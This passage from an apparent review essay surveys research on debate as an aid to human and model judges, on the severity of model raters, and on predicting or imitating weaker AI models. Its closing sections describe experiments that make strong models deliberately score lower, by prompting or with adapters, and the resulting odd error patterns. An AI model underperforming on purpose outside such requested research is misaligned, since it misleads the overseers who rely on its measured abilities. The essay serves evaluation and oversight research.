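Recchia and colleagues tested people in a situation closer to ordinary use, where the model gives its own answer and the user knows it is usually right. They recruited 106 British freelancers to answer 48 two-option questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was right 75% of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

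The research questions didn't help. Participants who had them got 73% right, and those without them got 74%. Judging by the published spread of scores, the true benefit was probably no more than about one percentage point. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer from GPT-4.

After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Several wrote that they trusted the answer more because they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. That is plausible, but becoming more confident after an unsuccessful search for errors can also be reasonable, depending on how likely the search was to expose one. Here it wasn't very likely, since experts thought that only 39% of GPT-4's research questions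 would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

The 2025 version of *Confirmation bias* describes an earlier experiment by the same team that was closer to debate. In it, 192 people each answered four questions with help from GPT-3.5, which was right on exactly three of them. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Participants who first read the model's arguments for both answers scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest. The difference was not significant overall, but those who had read the arguments were clearly more accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

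### Did model judges predict what people would do?

Similarly, hearing the other side had helped Kenton and colleagues' model judges mainly when the strong model was wrong. Results from model judges also correctly predicted that people would do better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that earlier experiments had found this advantage for both human and model judges when the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

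Weak models are less reliable for predicting how accurate people will be. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, judge claims about COVID-19. After reading debates between two copies of GPT-4o, the people were right 70.1% of the time, up from 63.2%. Model judges without special instructions almost matched this average, at 69.8%, but models that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%. Rahman and colleagues see the higher score as a sign that such models could make good supervisors. However, it overestimated human accuracy by about eight points, so imitating the participants made the prediction worse.

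The most direct comparison of human and AI judges is in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about 100 little-known aspects of science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair. People and weaker models chose the statement they thought was true before and after reading a debate.

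The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. The table shows the results for five commercial models. For the results in the right-hand column, the researchers told the models to hold a true general belief about the topic in half the trials and a false one in the other half.

| Judge | No instructions | Told what to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% to 78.9% | 52.3% to 50.8% |
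| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% to 90.4% | 51.5% to 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% to 84.8% | 53.8% to 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% to 96.0% | 52.5% to 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% to 91.3% | 50.3% to 60.1% |

The models already knew most of the answers, so without instructions they weren't weak judges. Debate had little room to improve their accuracy and, on average, barely changed it.

Telling the model judges what to believe brought their starting scores down to about the human level, but it made their accuracy depend unnaturally on whether the assigned belief was true. Before the debate, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time with a true belief and 13% with a false one. After the debate, its score with a false belief fell to 8%, so it was still following the instruction. As with simulated students, the prompt changed the model's answers without giving it a novice's knowledge. Smaller open models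 didn't solve the problem either. Gemma 3 4B started at 72.3%, well above the people, and fell to 47.5% after reading the debates.

The human gain of 16 points is probably an overestimate. That group started below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps by bad luck, and would probably have improved somewhat anyway. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. The three gains average about 10 points, almost the same as the gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructed beliefs. But a designer could not have known in advance to trust this model, and the average gain across all five models with instructed beliefs was only 3.5 points.

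The debates also improved the accuracy of human panels more than that of model panels. When the researchers combined people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. For panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, it rose only from 52.5% to 55.3%, probably because copies of one model share most of their mistakes.

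### How severe are model raters?

The judges discussed so far chose between a right and a wrong answer. In many evaluations, judges instead rate a text, such as on how helpful or offensive it is. Even if a model ranks the texts in the same order as people, it may rate them more strictly or more leniently than they do.

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, measured this with an extended Rasch model. They used a collection of social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. The model describes the odds that a rater chooses one response over the next milder one:

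log odds = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − severity of the rater − threshold for the response

"Severity" is a confusing term here, because severe raters demand more before calling a comment hateful and so flag fewer comments. As in the ordinary Rasch model, a one-unit difference in severity changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7. If a typical person is equally likely to choose "agree" and "strongly agree" for an insulting comment, a rater whose severity is one unit lower will choose "strongly agree" 73% of the time when deciding between those two.

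All nine models in the main comparison called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Models and people ranked the comments in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. A designer could use such a model to find the most hateful comments in a large collection, but would overestimate how many of the collection's comments people would find hateful.

Severity rose with general capability across a larger set of 33 models (correlation 0.52). Since the main models were all less severe than the median person, this suggests that more capable models came closer to human standards. Using a weak model to stand in for an ordinary rater could therefore increase the error in overall severity. But capability accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in severity, and models from the same company could differ greatly.

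Weaker models were also more sensitive to the order of the questions. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order, only the four least capable models' answers changed significantly, out of nine models tested. Those four models' odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring responses fell by a quarter to almost a half.

Matching the models' ratings to people's would require a separate severity correction for each question. The models were more likely to label a comment as hate speech than their overall severity would suggest, but less likely to label it as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. They seem to have interpreted the questions about extreme content more literally than people did.

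Other studies have found that models' ratings can correlate highly with people's but still differ in level. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 model judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human ratings, but only 27 also passed a test of whether they gave the same ratings as people. *EuroExec* (2026), which tested models on business decisions, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratings correlated better with people's ratings than people's ratings did with each other. But the model scored the best answers too high and the worst too low, so a company that used it to decide whether a small improvement was worth paying for would overestimate the improvement.

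The direction of the error can also change with the task. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), strong models gave debate speeches lower scores than people did, whereas the models in the hate speech study called comments hateful more readily than people did. A designer who has measured a model's severity on one task can't apply the same correction to another. For each new task, some people from the target group need to rate a sample that runs from clearly bad to clearly good, so the designer can see where on the scale the model's ratings differ from theirs.

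## Predicting and imitating weaker AI models

Evaluation designers can usually run a weaker AI model on every item and see which ones it gets wrong, which they can rarely do with students or patients. They need predictions when the model isn't available, for example when a company is choosing test questions for a small model it hasn't finished training. A designer can then ask a stronger model which questions the small one will miss, or try to make the stronger model answer as the small one would.

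Imitating a weaker model and predicting its answers make opposite demands on the stronger model. *HACHIMI-II* (2026), a paper on simulating school pupils, points out that a model must suppress its knowledge to act as a weak student. Predicting the student's next answer requires that knowledge, because the model needs the correct solution to judge where the student will go wrong. In simulated tutoring conversations, a prediction-based method reproduced pupils' real errors 1.8 to 5.1 times as often as the best competing method.

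### Training a predictor on past answers

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained one model to predict when other models are right. Their method has four steps:

1. Eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters answer questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, in their own words.
2. A judging model with the answer key marks each response right or wrong.
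3. The researchers train Qwen3-8B on about 10,000 records from each model. A record contains the question, the model's name, its response and the mark.
4. Given a new question and response, the trained predictor estimates the probability that the response is correct.

The table shows how often its predictions were right on about 3,500 new questions, compared with a predictor trained only on the answers of the model in question.

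| Model to predict | Among the eight training models? | Predictor trained on this model alone | Predictor trained on eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 79.6% | 83.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | No | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | No | 87.3% | 87.1% |

The general predictor did about as well on models it had never seen as predictors trained on those models' own answers. But the accuracy percentages make it look better than it is. Gemma 3 27B answered 78.8% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be right about that often. A more useful measure is the AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The general predictor ranked answers well, scoring 0.88 on both unseen models.

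For an evaluation designer, the bigger problem is that the predictor had already read the weaker model's responses. The designer has to run the weaker model to get them, and a designer who has an answer key could simply mark them. This version of the predictor therefore replaces the answer key but not the weaker model. Xiao and colleagues also trained predictors that see only the question. Judging by the published differences, the general one was right about 72% of the time, compared with 79% when it also saw which option the model had chosen.

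Much of the predictor's skill seems to come from knowledge of the subject matter. Leaving out the answering model's name during training lowered accuracy only from 78.9% to 76.3% when the predictor was shown the chosen option.

The predictor also transferred less well to a new test than to a new model. After training on MMLU, it ranked answers to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, just as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did (0.896 against 0.895). But its probabilities were off by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the one trained on TriviaQA. Adjusting the probabilities with 5% of the new dataset, about 700 marked answers, cut the error to 3.1 points.

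### Asking the model itself

Asking the weaker model which questions it will get wrong may have little advantage over asking another model. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little special knowledge of their own correctness. In one test, they trained Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. This is weak evidence, because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so neither model did better than always predicting success.

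Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran a better test. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activity of either that model or a different one as it read the question. On full test sets, the other model's activity was usually about as informative as the model's own. They suspected this was because any two models were usually both right or both wrong, which happened on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. On questions that only one of the two got right, a model's own activity gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for maths. That makes sense if models have memorised different facts but the same calculations are hard for all of them.

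Even this small advantage may not show up in a model's statements about itself. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) examined the stated confidence of 20 frontier models on six benchmarks. On factual recall, the models' confidence ranked questions in largely the same order of difficulty, and the models differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said they couldn't answer it. The paper found no significant evidence that differences in confidence between models reflected differences in their abilities. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly found, for behaviour in general, that an outside model predicted a model's behaviour better than that model did itself when both read the same record, although both predicted poorly (correlations of 0.28 and 0.19).

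In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) compared models' predictions with a simple average. They tested 33 models that can read images. Before a model answered any test questions, they showed it two examples of one kind of task, such as counting objects, and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would get right. They then checked, for pairs of tasks, whether the model had predicted a lower score for the one it was worse at.

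The 26 open models in this analysis picked the harder task of a pair in 52% of cases, barely better than chance. Choosing the task on which the other open models had lower average accuracy was correct in 94%. Both figures give more weight to pairs with larger differences. Even a model that predicted its average accuracy well could misjudge particular tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average of 86% and scored 87%, but it predicted its lowest score for finding small details in large images, where it scored 94%.

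These models were predicting their own accuracy, so the results don't show how well a strong model would predict a weaker one. A designer who wants to know which kinds of tasks will be hard for a new small model can still average the results of existing models, without asking any model for a forecast. That average won't show how accurate the new model is overall, but a few marked answers from that model will. When Kim and Moon gave each model 15 of its own marked answers per task, the average error of its predictions fell from 22 to 12 points. It was at least as accurate to use the share of right answers among those 15 as the prediction.

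### Asking a stronger model

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025), three models predicted whether six other models, some of them much weaker, would answer each of 100 maths and logic questions correctly. The predictors saw a short description of each model without its name, and learned the results after every 25 questions. Four of the six models answered between 90% and 97% of the questions correctly, while Claude 3 Haiku answered 38% correctly and Gemma 2 2B 22%.

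The forecasts were right 79.1% of the time, or 81.5% when the forecasters also bet imaginary money on them. A rule of always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time. The forecasters couldn't have known this rule at the start, but they could probably have worked it out from the results of the first 25 questions. In the betting version, accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last, about what the rule would achieve. The forecasters may therefore have learned which models were weak without learning which questions those models would miss.

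At first, the forecasters were too optimistic about the weak models on complicated questions, as human experts often are about beginners. Their confidence was still informative, since 168 of their 170 largest bets were right. However, at least one forecaster placed its large bets mainly on easy questions for strong models.

A designer can also predict a model's failures from the results of a similar model. *FailureScope* (2026) tested this by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its failures from the most similar remaining model. This gave an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote. The designer needs some results from the weaker model to find its closest match, and the method can fail when those results are sparse. When *FailureScope* used several similar models instead of one, the AUROC ranged from 1.00 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.51, about chance, for Yi-34B, an older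 open model with few recorded results.

### A small model with the answer key

Models often get the same questions wrong, so a small model's mistakes can help predict a larger model's. Wu and Xiao (2026) tested this in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, using questions about words that a document defines in its own way. In one contract, "Trademarks" covers only the names in an attached list. Without the definition, a model may assume the usual meaning and answer incorrectly. On a set of questions with invented definitions, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 44% wrong when the document had redefined a common word, compared with 15% when a word kept its usual meaning.

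Small models were given the questions without the definitions and assigned a probability to each answer option. These probabilities were combined with the answer key to give each question a risk score. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter model predicted DeepSeek's errors with an AUROC of 0.85. The AUROC rose with model size, from 0.70 at half a billion parameters to 0.87 at 14 billion.

The answer key makes a large difference. Without it, the designer can see only how uncertain the small model is, and on redefined common words that uncertainty predicted the larger models' errors barely better than chance (0.52 to 0.54). The designer needs the key to tell the small model's confident errors from its confident correct answers.

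Here a weaker model predicts the errors of stronger ones, the reverse of what a designer usually needs. The overlap between models' errors suggests that prediction can work in both directions. Of the questions that the stronger GPT-6 Astra got wrong, DeepSeek also got 78% wrong, compared with an expected 29% if their errors were independent. DeepSeek answered the other 22% correctly, so the ordering assumption fails here too.

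### Does the better informed party predict better?

Predicting a weaker solver seems possible because someone who knows the right answer can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who is fooled can't guess the right answer. Peer prediction, a method for rewarding good answers without an answer key, draws on this idea. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several models answer a question. Another model, which the researchers call the expert although it may be very weak, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without seeing any other answer and then after seeing a second participant's. The second participant earns a score for helping:

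Score = log(probability after seeing the second answer) − log(probability before)

The score is positive if the second answer made the first more predictable. Qiu and colleagues argue that, in principle, a better informed participant can help the expert predict a less informed one, but not the other way round.

A small example shows that this isn't quite right. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be correct. Solver A is always right, while solvers B and C are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If A says yes, the chance that B says yes rises from 50% to 80%, and vice versa, so A and B earn the same score, log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. The two scores are equal for any pair of answers as long as the expert's probabilities are consistent, because the score depends only on how much more often the two answers occur together than they would by chance.

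A, the best solver, still earns the most, but this time because its answers have more in common with B's and C's than those two have with each other. The average score is 0.19 when A is paired with B or C, and only 0.07 when B is paired with C. A therefore earns 0.39 in total, while B and C earn 0.26 each.

The method could rank a common error above the truth, because models share many of their mistakes. If B and C always make the same mistakes, their score with each other rises to 0.69, and each earns 0.89 in total, more than twice as much as A. Qiu and colleagues prove that a participant gains nothing by giving a false answer when all the others are honest, but several participants can still honestly make the same mistake. In their experiments, larger Llama models earned higher average scores across 85 subject areas. This result shows that the ranking can work in practice, but it doesn't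 test whether the better informed model predicts the other one better.

*Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior* (Kong, Li et al., 2021) tested the premise more directly on people. For each of 152 questions, participants gave their own answer and said what they thought other people would answer. One question was how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another circle three times as wide. The correct answer is four, but 134 people said three and only 16 said four.

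The researchers ranked the answers so that, as far as possible, each person's own answer was above the answers they predicted others would give. If people predict answers worse than their own but not better ones, the correct answer should rank first. It did on 134 of the 152 questions, while the most popular answer was correct on 116. On one question, the method picked the correct answer even though only three people had given it and 74 had given the most popular wrong answer.

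The premise therefore holds often enough to be useful, but it has limits. In a puzzle about a witness who sees a taxi, people who gave the correct answer of 41% foresaw the common mistake of 80%. They didn't foresee the answers 12% and 20%, although people who answered 80% did. A designer who wants to know what mistakes the weakest solvers make may learn more from middling solvers than from the best ones. Participants also predicted only which wrong answers others would give, not how many people would give them, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether well-informed people can predict scores.

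### Lowering a strong model's score

In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied how to make a strong model perform like a weaker one. They built CAPLADDER, a set of 1,985 items: 495 maths problems, 499 programming tasks, 492 multiple-choice questions and 499 tool-use tasks. In the tool-use tasks, a model has to write a correct command for another program. They estimated the items' difficulty from the answers of six open models, each run at two settings.

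A good imitation has to meet three criteria:

- **Target score:** the model scores close to a requested share of its normal score.
- **Difficulty profile:** it scores about the same as a naturally weaker model on easy, medium and hard items.
- **Error distribution:** on items it normally gets right, its new mistakes resemble the weaker model's mistakes.

The main experiments used Qwen3.5-4B as the stronger model and Qwen3-1.7B as the weaker one. The researchers compared four ways of lowering the stronger model's score:

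1. They told the model to answer at a given percentage of its ability.
2. They raised its temperature, which makes its choice of words more random.
3. They added random noise to its weights.
4. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the weaker model's answers. They could then turn its influence up or down like a dial.

The table shows multiple-choice scores for prompting and for the adapter.

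| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5, prompted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | about 90% | 72.2% |
| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | about 90% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 89.6% | 35.6% |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested | not tested | 23.7% |

When asked to perform at 80% of its ability, Claude should have scored about 77%, but it scored slightly higher than normal. When asked for lower percentages, its score fell sharply. A score of 1.2% does not imitate a weak model, which could get about 25% by guessing at random.

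Telling GPT-5.6 to imitate a weak model left its score near 97%, but telling it to answer as a beginner student lowered the score to 32%, with its answers spread over all four letters. The beginner prompt lowered Qwen's score only from 90.2% to 83.5%. A designer therefore can't know in advance what score such a prompt will produce.

Raising the temperature or adding noise worked no better. Higher temperatures lowered the score by at most 13.4 points, and noise changed it by less than one point until the model suddenly collapsed. Gan and colleagues also tried rewarding the model during training for scoring close to a requested level, but in three attempts its score moved by only one or two points.

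The adapter missed its targets by an average of 1.9 points, counting only the 80% and 60% targets on multiple-choice questions. Such a close match was partly luck, because the test set had 245 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about three points. On tool use, it missed by an average of 7 points.

A dial setting that works on one test may not work on another. The model scored 17 and 11 points above the target on two public benchmarks when it used the setting for 60% on the multiple-choice questions. A designer would have to find a new setting for each test by first running the model on marked items from that test.

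### The same score with different mistakes

The adapter could match the weaker model's score on multiple-choice questions, but not its difficulty profile.

| | Overall | Easy items | Medium items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model at full strength | 88.7% | 98.2% | 94.9% | 62.1% |
| Stronger model with adapter | 75.3% | 78.2% | 79.7% | 41.4% |
| Naturally weaker model | 73.4% | 83.3% | 86.7% | 15.2% |

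With the adapter, the model lost more easy items than the naturally weaker model and kept far more hard ones. The five-point difference on easy items could be due to chance, because the adapter's test included fewer than 60 items in each difficulty group. The 26-point difference on hard items is too large to be due to chance, but some of it may come from how the researchers measured difficulty. The weaker model was one of the six whose answers determined which items counted as hard, so its own failures helped define the hard group. A comparison with a weaker model whose answers weren't used to rate the items would be fairer.

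The adapter caused unusual mistakes, pushing the model towards option D on questions it normally got right. When the model's overall score matched the weaker model's, it chose D 46% of the time, while the weaker model chose no letter more than 28% of the time. When the researchers turned the adapter up until the model scored 50%, it chose D 74% of the time. At the most extreme setting, the model chose D in 97% of its new errors and scored 23.7%, which is the share of questions whose correct answer is D.

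The weaker model's answers were spread almost evenly over the four letters, so the model didn't learn this preference from it. The adapter appears to take a shortcut by making one letter slightly more likely on every question, which turns many close decisions into errors. When the researchers estimated the average increase from half the questions and removed it on the other half, the model recovered about half of its lost accuracy. Two Llama models came to favor option A in the same way.

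A designer who used such a model to find tempting distractors would mostly pick out the ones in position D. Shuffling the options between runs exposes the problem. Chess engines with limited search had a similar fault.

On tool use, the adapter's errors looked more natural. The table shows the mistakes on commands that the full-strength model got right.

| | Stronger model with adapter | Naturally weaker model |
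|---|---|---|
| One measure of how many details were wrong (shares in three groups) | 65%, 35%, 0% | 69%, 31%, 0% |
| Wrong value | 95% | 89% |
| Missing detail | 5% | 11% |

The difficulty profile on tool use was also closer to the weaker model's. One possible reason is that a command has no single letter for the adapter to favour. But the tool-use tasks also differed in subject, length and marking, and Gan and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause. The result comes from one family of models. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama, the weaker model completed only 5% of the tasks, too few for a useful comparison.

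The contrast between tool use and multiple choice also depends on how one describes an error. The researchers measured the difference between two sets of errors on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap) and accepted anything up to 0.15. The tool-use errors scored 0.09. When the adapter's overall score matched the weaker model's, the distribution of answer letters scored 0.036, so it also passed, despite the visible preference for D. When two people sorted the multiple-choice mistakes into categories such as faulty calculation or misunderstanding the question, the adapter's mix was almost identical to the weaker model's. A designer should therefore decide which kind of error matters for the evaluation before checking whether an imitation matches. Choosing distractors requires knowing which wrong option the model picks, so a match in broad categories is not enough.

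### Running the weaker model

The adapter was trained on the weaker model's answers, so anyone who can build one has usually been able to run the weaker model. Running that model directly gives its real score, the items it misses and its wrong answers, without any setting to adjust. It also takes less computing power per answer, because the weaker model has 1.7 billion parameters and the model with the adapter has four billion.

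The designer doesn't have to run the weaker model on every item. Two hundred randomly chosen questions are enough to estimate its score on a large pool with a standard error of at most 3.5 points. By comparison, the adapter's predictions were off by 11 and 17 points on new benchmarks.

Sometimes the designer can't run the weaker model, because the provider has withdrawn it or because unpublished questions can't be sent to an outside company. Saved answers from earlier tests can then help the designer find a similar model to run instead. *CritICL* (2026) found that models of different sizes from the same family tend to fail in similar ways, while models from different families have much less in common. The combined failures of several small models also resembled those of a larger relative more closely than any one small model's failures did. A small relative is therefore a better first choice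 than an unrelated model with the same overall score, and several relatives may be better still.

A model that doesn't exist yet has no saved answers. The designer can still use existing related models to predict which items will be hard for it, but its overall score will remain uncertain until an early version can answer some questions.

A designer may also need a level of ability that no available model has. In CAPLADDER, Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters scored 51%, 73% and 88% on the multiple-choice questions, so none of them can stand in for a solver that scores 60%. A designer could combine two models' results to get an expected score of 60%, using the smallest model's answers on a random 59% of the questions and the next one's on the rest. The mixture would not behave like a single solver, because it could answer a question correctly and then miss a very similar one,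 but all its mistakes would be ones that a weaker model had really made.
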